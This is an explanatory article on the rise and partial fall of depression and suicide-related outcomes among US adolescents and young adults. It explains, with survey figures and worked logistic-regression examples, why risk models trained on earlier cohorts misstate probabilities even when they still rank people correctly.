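# Rising depression among adolescents and young adults, and prediction models trained on earlier cohorts

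## Why a model trained on people born earlier may misjudge young people today

Depression became much more common among American adolescents and young adults during the 2010s. Rates in national surveys peaked around 2021 and have partly come down since. Researchers have built statistical models that estimate a young person's risk of depression or of a suicide attempt, and some were trained on data from people who came of age before most of the rise. Such a model can rank today's young people by risk roughly correctly and still give each of them the wrong probability.

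The National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) is a yearly US government household survey of people aged 12 or older. It counts a major depressive episode (MDE) when a respondent reports two weeks or more with at least five of nine symptoms, one of which must be low mood or lost interest. Twenge, Cooper and colleagues found in *Age, Period, and Cohort Trends in Mood Disorder and Suicide-Related Outcomes* (2019) that the past-year prevalence of MDE, meaning the share of people who had an episode in the past year, rose 63 percent among Americans aged 18 to 25, from about 8 in 100 in 2009 to about 13 in 100 in 2017.

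Suppose a team fits a model to the young adults of 2009 and a health service runs it on the young adults of 2017. If the two groups report the same mix of risk factors, the model will predict 8 cases per 100 people, but there will be 13. A service that plans its appointments from the model's total will have over a third fewer than it needs.

### What the model stores

A prediction model is a formula that turns facts about a person, called predictors, into a probability of an outcome. Researchers fit the formula to data from a group of people called the training sample. The most common model in this field is logistic regression, which works with log odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 8 percent means odds of 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, and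 log odds of −2.44. For 13 percent the log odds are −1.90, and for 50 percent they are zero. Log odds can take any value, so a model can add up contributions from many predictors without producing a probability below 0 or above 1.

Here is a small model with invented numbers. Its predictors are four of the eleven that Rocha, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Adolescents at Risk for Depression*, used in a real one, and each takes the value 1 if it applies and 0 if not:

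log odds of an MDE this year = −3.15 + 0.6 (female) + 0.4 (school failure) + 0.8 (social isolation) + 0.9 (childhood maltreatment)

A man to whom none of the four predictors applies has log odds of −3.15, or a risk of about 4 percent. A socially isolated woman with a past school failure has log odds of −3.15 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.8 = −1.35, or a risk of about 21 percent.

The first number, −3.15, is the constant term, and it depends heavily on how common depression was in the training sample. Suppose half the sample are women, 20 percent report school failure, 10 percent isolation and 15 percent maltreatment, all independently of one another. The model's average prediction is then 8.1 percent. If the sample's true rate was also 8.1 percent, the two match because of how the model was fitted. Fitting a logistic regression means choosing the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable.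 For the constant, this means the predicted probabilities over the whole sample must add up to the number of people who had the outcome. *Probability calibration*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, calls this the balance property.

If 13 in 100 of the same people had been depressed and the four coefficients were unchanged, the constant would have been about −2.6. The isolated woman's predicted risk would then be 31 percent, even though her answers are the same.

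Arrest prediction is a real example. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, fitted a logistic regression for arrest in early adulthood to Chicagoans born between 1979 and 1988, then refitted it to Chicagoans born in the mid-1990s, who grew up as arrests fell. The constant dropped from −0.770 to −1.696. When applied unchanged to the younger group, the older model overstated the risk of arrest, a kind of systematic error that Montana and colleagues named cohort bias. Several other coefficients also changed, so the change in the constant was only part of the problem.

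The balance property also makes the problem hard to notice for the people who build the model. The average prediction automatically matches the average outcome in the training sample, so checking that they match does not show how well the model will do ten years later.

### Ranking people and stating their risk

A prediction model should have two separate qualities, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed risks. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20 percent risk have the outcome.

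Ten people are enough to show how the two come apart, if one reads them as a population in miniature.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk (%) | 16 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Episode that year | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Pairing each of the three people who had an episode with each of the seven who did not gives 21 pairs. In all of them the person who had the episode has the higher score, so the AUROC is 1. But the predicted risks add up to 0.8 cases, and there were 3. Multiplying every prediction by 3.75 would bring the total to 3 without changing the order, so the AUROC would still be 1 and could not be used to choose between the two sets of predictions.

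Whether understated risk matters depends on how the model is used. A school counsellor who has time for twenty students and takes the twenty with the highest scores needs only the ranking. A clinic that refers everybody above a 20 percent risk needs accurate probabilities, and so does a doctor who tells a patient the number. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give an example from heart disease in *Calibration*. Two British models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but one was well calibrated and the other overstated risk. At the customary 20 percent threshold, the well-calibrated one would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206. A depression model that understates risk would instead miss people who should have been above the threshold.

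Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) conclude in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, from studies across medicine, that a model's calibration tends to worsen over time more than its ability to rank people by risk. AUROC measures only ranking, so a good AUROC on recent data does not show that the predicted probabilities are accurate.

### Age, period and cohort

Rates of depression can differ between groups of people for three reasons. An age effect comes from how old people are. For example, the risk of developing a first mood disorder rises at puberty and peaks in the mid-20s. A period effect comes from the year of the survey and affects people of all ages. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and stays with them as they get older.

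Most models include age, but few include the calendar year or year of birth, so they give the same prediction for otherwise similar people who grew up in very different times. Sampson (2026), in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, describes two Chicago men of the same race and similar family and neighbourhood backgrounds, one born in the early 1980s and the other in the mid-1990s. The two men have the same values on the usual predictors, yet by age 20 the mid-1990s cohort had half the arrest rate of children born in the early to mid-1980s.

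Whether the rise in depression is a period effect or a cohort effect changes which age groups a model misjudges, and for how long. A pure period effect would make a model for fifty-year-olds as inaccurate as one for twenty-year-olds, and both might become accurate again when conditions changed. With a cohort effect, the error moves up the age range year by year, so a model for thirty-year-olds that worked well until recently would start to fail about now, as people born in the late 1990s reach thirty.

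No survey can fully separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year, because birth year is survey year minus age. Twenty-year-olds in 2009 and twenty-year-olds in 2017 are the same age but differ in both survey year and birth year, so comparing them cannot show which of the two explains a difference in depression. More generally, suppose the log odds of depression equal a × age + p × year + c × birth year. Since age − year + birth year is always zero, adding any number k to a, subtracting it from p and adding it to c leaves every prediction the same. A steady period trend therefore fits the data exactly as well as a steady cohort trend combined with a different age trend. Surveys can identify bends in the trends, but any method that divides the straight-line part among age, period and cohort does so by assumption.

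Published studies differ on how much of the rise they attribute to birth year (cohort) and how much to survey year (period). Twenge and colleagues fitted a smooth curve for age and let each survey year and each birth year shift the rate up or down around an average. Among adults, they attributed the rise mainly to cohort. With age and year held constant, 7.3 percent of those born in 1982 had a depressive episode in the past year, against 12.8 percent of those born in 1997. The same method pointed mainly to period among adolescents aged 12 to 17. *Mixed Signals in Child and Adolescent Mental Health and Well‐Being Indicators* used a different survey and estimator, and measured the number of poor mental health days in the past month among people aged 18 to 25. It found a clear period effect, about two extra days by 2019, and smaller, less certain cohort effects for some people born around 1998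 to 2000.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the ages in each sample. If a sample includes only young people, a change that affects only the young looks like a change affecting all ages, because there are no older adults to compare them with. The adult sample of Twenge and colleagues included people over 65, and past-year depression barely changed among those over 30, so the method attributed the rise to birth year. Both results may well describe the same rise in depression among young people.

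Someone maintaining a model doesn't need to settle that argument, but should want to know whether the raised risk lasts as people age. Some evidence suggests that it does, for at least a few years. *Depressive Symptoms in Adolescence and Young Adulthood* followed 36,552 US respondents over time. Among women born from 1997 to 2001, the share with high symptoms fell from 19.1 percent at 18 to 12.1 percent at 21 to 22, which was still higher than in any earlier cohort at that age. Among men of the same cohort, the share rose from 13.4 to 15.6 percent.

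### Where such models are in use, and why their data are old

Some models are built to predict depression before it starts. Rocha and colleagues asked 15-year-olds in Pelotas, Brazil, about things a teacher or nurse could easily find out, such as school failure, fights and relations with parents, and used the answers to predict who would have depression at 18. They left out anyone with signs of earlier depression.

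Other models screen whole groups for suicide risk. *Development and validation of a machine learning-based screening tool* (Li, Cheng and colleagues) describes one built from a 2022 cohort of school students in southern China. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) studies a score that uses 14 answers from a US school survey to estimate whether a student has attempted suicide in the past year.

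A third use is in health systems, where software can compute a patient's risk from the records of each visit. Ma and colleagues cite work by Penfold and colleagues on 1.4 million outpatient visits by 256,823 adolescents. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) covers models of this type, which estimate the risk of a suicide attempt in the year after a visit. It lists changes in diagnostic coding and in prevalence among the things that make these models unreliable.

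The training data behind a forecast are always some years old, because a three-year outcome takes three years to observe. The Pelotas adolescents were born in 1993 and answered the questions at 15. Psychologists interviewed them again in 2011 and 2012, and the paper came out in 2021. Applying the score to a 15-year-old in 2026 means judging a person born around 2011 by the experience of people who are now 33.

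Shorter follow-up reduces the wait for results less than one might hope. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* followed emergency department patients aged 10 to 18 for as little as six months. The visits took place between September 2019 and August 2021, and follow-up ended in March 2022, but the analysis ran until December 2024, more than three years after the last visit. A score like the one Ma and colleagues studied avoids this wait because its predictors and outcome come from the same questionnaire, but it starts to go out of date as soon as it is used.

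Prediction models often stay in use for a long time. In criminal justice, according to Montana and colleagues, they commonly go ten or even fifteen years between updates. New York City's pretrial agency developed its risk instrument in 2003 and used it without an update until 2020. A depression model with the same history would have kept its original constant throughout the rise in depression in the 2010s.

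### What the user of an old model has to find out

Anyone who wants to apply an older model to young people now first needs to know how much the rate of the outcome has changed since the training data were collected. The change has differed between girls and boys and between twenty-year-olds and forty-year-olds. It also matters whether it reflects a change in illness, in people's readiness to report it, or in how the survey measures it. The effect on the predicted probabilities depends on whether the risk factors have become more common and whether each still carries the same risk. These answers, along with the model's performance on recent young people whose outcomes are known and the performance of similar models in later periods, determine whether to leave the model alone, change only its constant, or refit it completely.

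## Measuring how much rates have changed, and for whom

A fair comparison between an old model's training sample and the people it scores today requires depression rates from the same survey question and age group. The usual source for major depressive episodes in the United States is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH). Twenge and colleagues broke down its results by age, birth year, sex, ethnicity and income.

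### The rise from 2005 to 2017

Their data came from 611,880 people: 212,913 adolescents aged 12 to 17 surveyed between 2005 and 2017, and 398,967 adults surveyed between 2008 and 2017. Respondents answered on a computer for privacy, and the response rate averaged about 65 percent. The survey deliberately includes more young people than a random sample would, so Twenge and colleagues weighted the answers to match the US population.

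The MDE figures are comparable across years from 2005 for adolescents and from 2009 for adults. The survey asks the two groups slightly different questions about how depression interferes with daily life, so the drop between ages 17 and 18 in the table below may be partly due to the questions.

The share of adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8.7 percent in 2005 to 13.2 percent in 2017, and among girls it rose from 13.1 to 19.9 percent. Nearly all of the increase came after 2010. Among people aged 18 to 25, the rate rose from about 8 to 13 percent, but the rise varied by age within that group. Narrower age bands show the age at which it stopped.

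| Age | 2009 (%) | 2013 (%) | 2017 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 14–15 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
| 16–17 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 17.8 |
| 18–19 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| 20–21 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| 22–23 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 12.8 |
| 24–25 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| 26–29 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| 30–34 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 35–49 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 50–64 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 65 and over | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

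In 2009, 21-year-olds were slightly less likely than 40-year-olds to report a depressive episode, but by 2017 they were twice as likely. The rate rose less among people in their late twenties, and it stayed flat or fell among those aged 30 to 64. The changes over these years therefore posed little problem for models used with middle-aged people, at least in terms of that group's overall rate.

The size of the rise depends a lot on the years compared. Twenge and colleagues report a 122 percent increase from 2009 to 2017 at ages 20 to 21, the largest of any group, but 2009 was an unusually low year for that group. The rate was 8.5 percent in 2010, and the increase from 2010 to 2017 is 79 percent. At ages 22 to 25, more than half of the rise came between 2016 and 2017, and some of that is probably sampling noise. For a narrow age band, an average over two or three years is a safer baseline than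 any one year.

Adults in the same survey also answered the Kessler-6, six questions about how often in the past 30 days they felt, for example, nervous, hopeless or worthless. Scores run from 0 to 24, and 13 or more counts as serious psychological distress. Among people aged 18 to 25, the share with serious distress rose from 7.7 percent in 2008 to 13.1 percent in 2017, while at ages 35 to 49 it barely changed, from 5.3 to 5.4 percent. So the pattern by age doesn't depend on the particular questions that define an MDE, although the same people answered both sets.

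### How the analysis separated birth year from survey year

Twenge and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression in which some terms are ordinary coefficients and others are random draws from a common distribution. For adults it has this form:

log odds of an MDE = constant + b₁ × age + b₂ × age² + u(birth year) + v(survey year)

The age terms are ordinary coefficients. Each birth year has its own adjustment u and each survey year its own adjustment v, and the model assumes that both scatter around zero. Without this assumption, the model could not separate the three effects, because any two of age, survey year and birth year determine the third. When a trend could belong to either birth year or survey year, the model is fitted with whichever split needs less extreme adjustments.

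The spread of the adjustments indicates how much each factor matters. Among adults, the standard deviation in log odds was 0.182 for birth year and 0.063 for survey year. The model's average adult rate is 9.6 percent. An adjustment one standard deviation above average raises that to about 11.3 percent for birth year and about 10.1 percent for survey year. Among adolescents, survey year mattered more, with a standard deviation of 0.209 compared with 0.034 for birth year.

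Adjusted for age and birth year, the model's estimate for adults rose only from 9.3 percent in 2009 to 10.1 percent in 2017, while its estimate for adolescents rose from 9.1 percent in 2010 to 14.8 percent in 2017.

The model's estimate of 14.8 percent for adolescents in 2017 is higher than the survey's weighted estimate of 13.2 percent. One likely reason is that Twenge and colleagues could not use the survey weights in the mixed model. The weighted figure is the better baseline rate, and the model's estimates are best kept for comparing groups.

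Beller (2022), in *Age-period-cohort analysis of depression trends*, explains that this kind of model first estimates the effect of age and then divides what is left between survey year and birth year. It also assumes that the three don't interact. Simulations have shown that it can underestimate cohort effects, and that it can go wrong when the cohort trend is a straight line.

The model assumes no interaction between age and survey year, but a change confined to the young is such an interaction. This is probably why the rise among adults ended up in the birth-year term. Data that end in 2017 can't show whether people born in the late 1990s will still have high rates at 40.

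### Girls and boys, ethnicity and income

Twenge and colleagues ran the same kind of model separately by group. Among adult women, the rate was 8.9 percent for those born in 1982 and 15.3 percent for those born in 1999. The corresponding rates among men were 5.5 and 7.1 percent.

For adolescents, they compared 2010 with 2017. The last column of the table below gives the change in log odds, calculated from their percentages. If nothing else about a group had changed, adding this amount to a logistic regression's intercept would match the change in that group's rate.

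| Adolescents aged 12–17 | 2010 (%) | 2017 (%) | Relative rise | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 14.3 | 22.8 | 59% | 0.57 |
| Boys | 4.4 | 6.3 | 43% | 0.38 |
| White | 9.5 | 15.2 | 60% | 0.54 |
| Hispanic | 9.6 | 15.3 | 59% | 0.53 |
| Black | 8.3 | 8.7 | 5% | 0.05 |

How much more depression rose among girls than boys depends on the scale. In percentage points, the rise among girls was more than four times as large (8.5 against 1.9), but the relative increases were fairly close. On the log odds scale, which is the one that matters for a logistic model, the rise among girls was about one and a half times as large.

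Ethnicity made a much bigger difference than sex on that scale. A single correction that suited White and Hispanic adolescents in 2017 would have overstated the risk for Black adolescents, whose rate had hardly changed. Among adults, too, the increase between the 1982 and 1999 cohorts was largest for White Americans (from 8.5 to 13.2 percent), and there was no increase among Asian Americans.

The results for income are harder to use because the pattern differs between adolescents and adults. Among adolescents, the rise was largest in the highest-income families, from 10.5 to 14.2 percent, and smallest in the lowest-income families, from 9.6 to 10.1 percent. Among adults, it was largest in the lowest-income group, from 10.5 percent for the 1982 cohort to 17.0 percent for the 1999 cohort.

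The adolescent figures are also inconsistent. The largest rise in any income group is 35 percent, yet the same method finds a 63 percent rise for adolescents overall. The overall rate can't rise much faster than the rate in every income group unless many families moved between groups. The ordering of the income groups may well be right, but the sizes of their rises are not reliable enough to base a correction on.

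### Whether the excess lasts into the early twenties

The other long-running American series is Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of school students. Students rate how far they agree with a few statements such as "Life often seems meaningless", and researchers add up the answers to get a score, which is not a diagnosis.

Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, and colleagues analysed survey answers from students in grades 8, 10 and 12 from 1991 to 2018. According to Beller's summary, depressive symptoms increased, especially among girls, and cohort effects were minimal at best. This fits what Twenge and colleagues found for adolescents in NSDUH. But both samples contain only young people, which makes an analysis more likely to find a period effect.

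The follow-up, *Depressive Symptoms in Adolescence and Young Adulthood*, addresses a different question, using data from students whom Monitoring the Future contacts again after they leave school. About 2,450 of the roughly 15,000 final-year students surveyed each year join a panel and answer further questionnaires every two years. Keyes, Noah Kreski and Megan Patrick counted students as having high symptoms if they scored above 12 on a scale from 4 to 20, as about a tenth did across all years.

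The odds of high symptoms at 18 changed little across groups born from 1972 to 1996. Each five-year group born between 1977 and 1996 had odds between 0.88 and 1.04 times those of people born from 1972 to 1976. For people born from 1997 to 2001, the odds were 1.70 times those of the 1972 to 1976 group at 18, and 2.35 times at 21 to 22 (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 3.78). The difference did not shrink as these people left school, and it may have grown.

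The study also tested whether teenage symptoms had become more or less likely to persist. Across all cohorts, people with high symptoms at 18 had about 9.6 times the odds of high symptoms at 19 to 20, and 6.4 times the odds at 21 to 22. Neither ratio differed detectably by birth cohort, though the ratio at 21 to 22 should have fallen if the new depression of the 2010s were a passing teenage phase. In the most recent cohort, 46 percent of those with high symptoms at 18 also had them at 21 to 22, compared with 17 to 35 percent at either follow-up in earlier cohorts.

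The raw shares suggest that symptoms have become more persistent, but the stable odds ratio suggests no change. Both can be true if symptoms at 21 also became more common among people who had been well at 18. The sample may also have been too small to detect a change, since only 643 people from the youngest cohort answered at 21 to 22.

Among students in their final year in 1991, 26 percent were missing at the first follow-up, compared with 69 percent of those in their final year in 2015. Keyes and colleagues used the first questionnaire to give more weight to respondents who resembled those who had left the study. This helps only if the people who left were like the people who stayed in other respects, such as how they felt afterwards.

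The stable odds ratio is encouraging for prediction models. Earlier depression is one of the most useful predictors of later depression, and this is some evidence that its predictive weight has not weakened, even though far more young people now have had depression by 18.

### From the peak in 2021 to 2025

The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the US agency that runs NSDUH, has since published results up to 2025. The adolescent depression rate was still climbing before the pandemic. The follow-up study by Keyes and colleagues cites national figures that rose from 8.1 percent in 2009 to 15.9 percent in 2019, and from 11.4 to 23.4 percent among girls.

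The series then has a break between 2020 and 2021. In its *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, SAMHSA warns against combining data from the two sides of the break, so some of the increase after 2019 may come from the change of method. SAMHSA also asks users to work from the revised 2021 figures, because the ones it first published are not comparable with later years.

SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) gives the revised adolescent series: 20.8 percent in 2021, 19.5 in 2022, 18.1 in 2023, 15.4 in 2024 and 15.1 in 2025, a fall of more than a quarter in four years. Models updated at the height of the rise are the most likely to overpredict as a result. If nothing else had changed, a model whose predictions matched the 2021 adolescent rate would now predict about 138 cases for every 100 that occur.

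The last drop, from 15.4 to 15.1, is too small to show whether the decline continued in 2025. SAMHSA's pooled estimate for 2022 to 2024, from about 43,000 adolescents, has a standard error of 0.31 points. A single year has about a third of that sample, so its standard error should be around 0.5 points.

Young adults reached their highest rate a year later, in 2022. SAMHSA reports rates for ages 18 to 25 of 19.3 percent in 2021, 20.1 in 2022, 17.5 in 2023 and 15.9 in 2024. It also lists major depressive episodes among the problems that declined in this age group between 2021 and 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, the rate rose only from 9.6 to 10.0 percent at ages 26 to 49 and stayed near 4.5 percent at 50 and over. Young adults therefore had twice the rate of people aged 26 to 49 in 2021 and 1.6 times their rate in 2024.

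If high rates belonged permanently to particular birth years, the 3.4-point fall at ages 18 to 25 could come only from people growing into and out of the age group. Over three years, that replaces three of the eight single-year ages, so the newcomers would need rates about 9 points lower than those of the people they replaced.

But those newcomers, aged 18 to 20 in 2024, were 15 to 17 in 2021, when adolescent depression peaked. It is much more likely that many of the same people became less depressed, or at least reported less depression, as conditions changed. Some of the rise that Twenge and colleagues attributed to birth year was therefore probably less permanent than a birth-year effect would be.

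The steady rate at ages 26 to 49 is weak evidence either way, because three years replace only three of the 24 ages in that band. Even if the newcomers, born in the late 1990s, had rates 5 points above those of the people leaving it, the band's rate would rise by about 0.6 points, and the actual rise was 0.4. A user with a model for people aged 25 to 35 needs rates for a narrower band than the published summaries use, and SAMHSA's yearly detailed tables are a good place to start looking.

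In 2025 the rate seems to have fallen among adults over 25 as well. The rate for all adults, which had stayed between 8.2 and 8.8 percent since 2021, fell to 7.4 percent. People aged 18 to 25 make up only about 13 percent of adults, so to account for the whole drop, their rate would have had to fall from 15.9 to about 10 percent in one year.

Broader measures of mental illness have also declined. *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health*, from the Jed Foundation, a US youth suicide prevention charity, reports that the share of people aged 18 to 25 with any mental illness fell from about 33 percent in 2021 to 29 percent in 2025. The share with serious mental illness fell from about 17 to 12 percent. SAMHSA estimates both shares with a statistical model that it refitted for the 2025 release, so they aren't comparable with the figures in its earlier reports.

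Rates still differ widely between groups of adolescents. SAMHSA's *Major Depressive Episode or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025) pools data from 2022 to 2024 and reports a rate of 26.0 percent for girls and 9.8 percent for boys. The rate was 22.0 percent for multiracial adolescents, 19.2 percent for White adolescents, 17.6 percent for Hispanic adolescents, and 13.5 percent for both Black and Asian adolescents.

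The rate was 15.3 percent among adolescents in families below the poverty line and 18.3 percent among those in families with at least twice that income. Twenge and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. A model trained on adults might well have learned instead that poverty raises the risk.

The rate of 13.5 percent for Black adolescents is well above the 8.7 percent that Twenge and colleagues estimated for 2017. The comparison is rough because the methods differed before and after the break, but the rise seems to have reached Black adolescents later than White and Hispanic ones. A correction by ethnicity that was right in 2017 would probably be wrong now.

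A second government survey, the Youth Risk Behavior Survey (YRBS), covers students in grades 9 to 12 every two years. It uses a looser question, whether in the past year the student felt so sad or hopeless almost every day for two weeks or more that they stopped some usual activities. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which runs the survey, reported that 30 percent of students answered yes in 2013, 42 percent in 2021 and 40 percent in 2023. Between 2021 and 2023 the share fell from 57 to 53 percent among girls, and among boys it was 29 and then 28 percent. The peak came at the same time as in NSDUH, but the level is more than twice as high. A YRBS percentage therefore can't serve as a baseline for a model that predicts major depressive episodes, nor can an NSDUH percentage for a model that predicts answers to the YRBS question.

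### Suicidal thoughts and attempts

Many of the models in use predict suicide attempts, and rates of attempts have not always tracked rates of depression. Up to 2017, both rose among young people. Twenge and colleagues report that among people aged 20 to 21, the share with serious thoughts of suicide in the past year rose from 7.2 percent in 2008 to 12.0 percent in 2017, and the share who had attempted it rose from 1.1 to 2.0 percent.

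Suicide attempts are rare enough that yearly rates fluctuate a lot. At ages 24 to 25, the rate was 0.9 percent in 2008, 0.5 percent in 2013 and 1.1 percent in 2017, so the 2017 rate is about double the 2013 rate but only modestly higher than the 2008 rate.

Suicide rates rose over a wider range of ages than depression did. Between 2008 and 2016 the suicide rate increased by 29 percent at ages 26 to 29 and by 23 percent at ages 30 to 34, although depression had not increased at ages 30 to 34. Because suicide can rise when depression does not, it needs its own baseline.

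Suicide attempts among adolescents fell after 2021, as did depression. SAMHSA reports that 3.6 percent of adolescents attempted suicide in 2021, 2.7 percent in 2024 and 2.9 percent in 2025. In 2025, another 6.8 percent were not sure or did not want to answer, more than twice the share who said yes.

The share of adults who attempted suicide rose from 0.7 percent in 2021 to 0.9 percent in 2025, while adult depression fell. SAMHSA reports a decline in attempts at ages 18 to 25, so the increase must have come from people aged 26 and over. Lowering an adult suicide model's predictions because depression had become less common would move them in the wrong direction.

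### Other countries

Norway has the clearest parallel to the American rise. *Time trends in self-reported depressive symptoms, prescription of antidepressants, sedatives and hypnotics* covers adolescents aged 14 to 17 from 1996 to 2021. The share of girls with depressive symptoms doubled, from 14.2 to 28.7 percent, and boys had no such rise. The largest increase among girls came between 2006 and 2012, from 16.7 to 22.3 percent. American rates were flat until about 2010, so a model that assumed American timing would date the start of the Norwegian rise too late. The sex difference is sharper than in the American data, where boys' rates rose as well.

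Adolescents' mental health has worsened in Britain too, according to several studies cited in *A Global Decline in Adolescents' Subjective Well-Being*, a comparison of 46 countries.

Depressive symptoms rose among both girls and boys in Yunnan, China. *Secular Trends in Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents in Yunnan, Southwest China* reports that the average symptom score rose from 13.00 in 2018 to 14.78 in 2022, with girls going from 13.51 to 15.68 and boys from 12.47 to 13.79.

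The standard deviation of scores also rose, from 8.12 to 10.53. This matters more than the modest rise in the average, because a screening model is meant to identify students above a high cut-off. When scores spread out as well as shift upwards, the number of those students grows more than it would from the shift in the average alone. The series covers only five years, most of them during the pandemic, so it can't show whether the change began earlier or has since reversed.

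In Germany, by contrast, depressive symptoms fell among people aged 40 and over. Beller analysed 33,723 responses from this age group, collected in five waves from 2002 to 2017, and found that the average symptom score, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 0.50 to 0.44. Once the analysis allowed for age and survey year, people born between about 1930 and 1950 had fewer symptoms than earlier or later generations.

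People born from 1970 to 1975 scored about 0.2 standard deviations above those born from 1940 to 1945, roughly the usual gap between women and men. The trends were similar for both sexes, unlike in the American and Norwegian data.

The German result is compatible with the American one, since past-year depression in the United States did not rise among people aged 30 to 64 either. But the German result covers nobody born after the late 1970s, so a team in Germany with a model for adolescents could not use it to learn about its own users. A repeated school survey would be more useful to them.

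### Rates to look up

The table below gives the share of Americans who had a major depressive episode in the past year, according to NSDUH. The figures up to 2017 come from Twenge and colleagues, except the 2009 figure for adolescents. That figure and the data for 2019 come from the follow-up study by Keyes and colleagues. The 2018 figure comes from *They Saw It Coming*, a paper on the mental health of creative students. Everything from 2021 onwards comes from SAMHSA.

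The sign ≈ marks a value calculated from published ones. Values for whole age groups are averages over narrower age bands, and they fall within about 0.3 percentage points of the published total wherever one is available. Values for boys before 2020 are calculated from the total and the girls' rate, assuming girls make up 49 percent of the age group. The same method gives 9.7 percent for boys in 2022 to 2024, compared with SAMHSA's published figure of 9.8 percent.

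Readers can compare the row for the years when the training sample was surveyed with the row for the most recent year, within the same column. If one row is from before 2020 and the other from after, part of the difference may come from changes in the survey rather than in depression rates.

| Year | Ages 12–17 (%) | Girls 12–17 (%) | Boys 12–17 (%) | Ages 18–25 (%) | Ages 26–49 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
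| 2005 | 8.7 | 13.1 | ≈4.5 | – | – |
| 2009 | 8.1 | 11.4 | ≈4.9 | ≈8.1 | ≈7.7 |
| 2011 | ≈8.2 | – | – | ≈8.2 | ≈8.1 |
| 2013 | ≈10.5 | – | – | ≈8.9 | ≈7.7 |
| 2015 | ≈12.5 | – | – | ≈10.3 | ≈7.6 |
| 2017 | 13.2 | 19.9 | ≈6.8 | ≈13.2 | ≈7.8 |
| 2018 | about 14 | – | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 15.9 | 23.4 | ≈8.7 | – | – |
| *Break in the series* | | | | | |
| 2021 (revised) | 20.8 | – | – | 19.3 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 19.5 | – | – | 20.1 | 9.7 |
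| 2023 | 18.1 | – | – | 17.5 | 10.2 |
| 2024 | 15.4 | – | – | 15.9 | 10.0 |
| 2022–2024 average | 17.7 | 26.0 | 9.8 | ≈17.8 | ≈10.0 |
| 2025 | 15.1 | – | – | lower than in 2021 | – |

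## Checking whether the rise is illness, reporting or a change of survey

The rates in the table above come from survey answers. They can rise because more people are ill, because ill people have become more willing to say so, because people now describe milder distress as depression, or because the survey has changed its questions or reached different respondents. Rates based on medical records can also rise because doctors diagnose the same illness more often.

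### How the reason changes the correction

When young people report more depression on a questionnaire than a model predicts, raising the model's constant term will make its predictions match their answers again, whatever the reason for the rise. But the reason matters if a clinic reads the prediction as a person's chance of being ill. If earlier respondents hid their symptoms, the old model understated illness all along, and the higher constant makes its estimates more accurate. If young people now answer yes to milder distress, the higher constant makes the model overstate illness.

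When doctors diagnose a larger share of the people who are ill, raising the constant in a model that predicts diagnoses in the medical record gives a health service the right number of diagnoses to expect, but it does not show that more people are ill.

Suicide deaths and attempts that reach a hospital don't depend on what people admit in a questionnaire, so if only candour has changed, they are as common as before. But models of suicide risk often use self-reported symptoms as predictors, so their predictions can still go wrong. For example, a hypothetical logistic model for a suicide attempt, with a constant of −4 and a coefficient of 2 for persistent sadness, gives a student a risk of 1.8 percent without persistent sadness and 11.9 percent with it. If 30 percent of students report sadness, the average prediction is 4.8 percent. If 42 percent do, only because more students admit it, the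 average is 6.0 percent, and the model overstates attempts by a quarter. The share of US high school students reporting persistent sadness rose from 30 to 42 percent between 2013 and 2021.

### Suicide deaths and emergency visits

The best reason to think that much of the rise is real is that suicide deaths among young people rose too. *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes* (Corredor-Waldron and Currie, 2023) cites national suicide rates that rose between 2007 and 2017 from 0.9 to 2.5 per 100,000 at ages 10 to 14, and from 6.7 to 11.8 at ages 15 to 19. *Notes from the Field*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that the rate at ages 10 to 24 rose by 62 percent between 2007 and 2021.

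Twenge and colleagues also cite Mercado, Holland and Leemis (2017), who studied emergency department visits for self-inflicted injuries among people aged 10 to 24 from 2001 to 2015. Visits increased most among the youngest patients and among girls and women, the groups in which depression rose most.

Suicide deaths among young people have since fallen, as depression has. The rate for ages 10 to 24 fell from 11 deaths per 100,000 in 2021 to 9.7 in 2024, according to Jed Foundation figures published in Briefly, a news digest. For ages 15 to 34, the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention reports a fall from 15.9 to 15.2 between 2023 and 2024. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports nearly 250 more deaths in 2025 than in 2024, but its 2025 figures are provisional and cover all ages.

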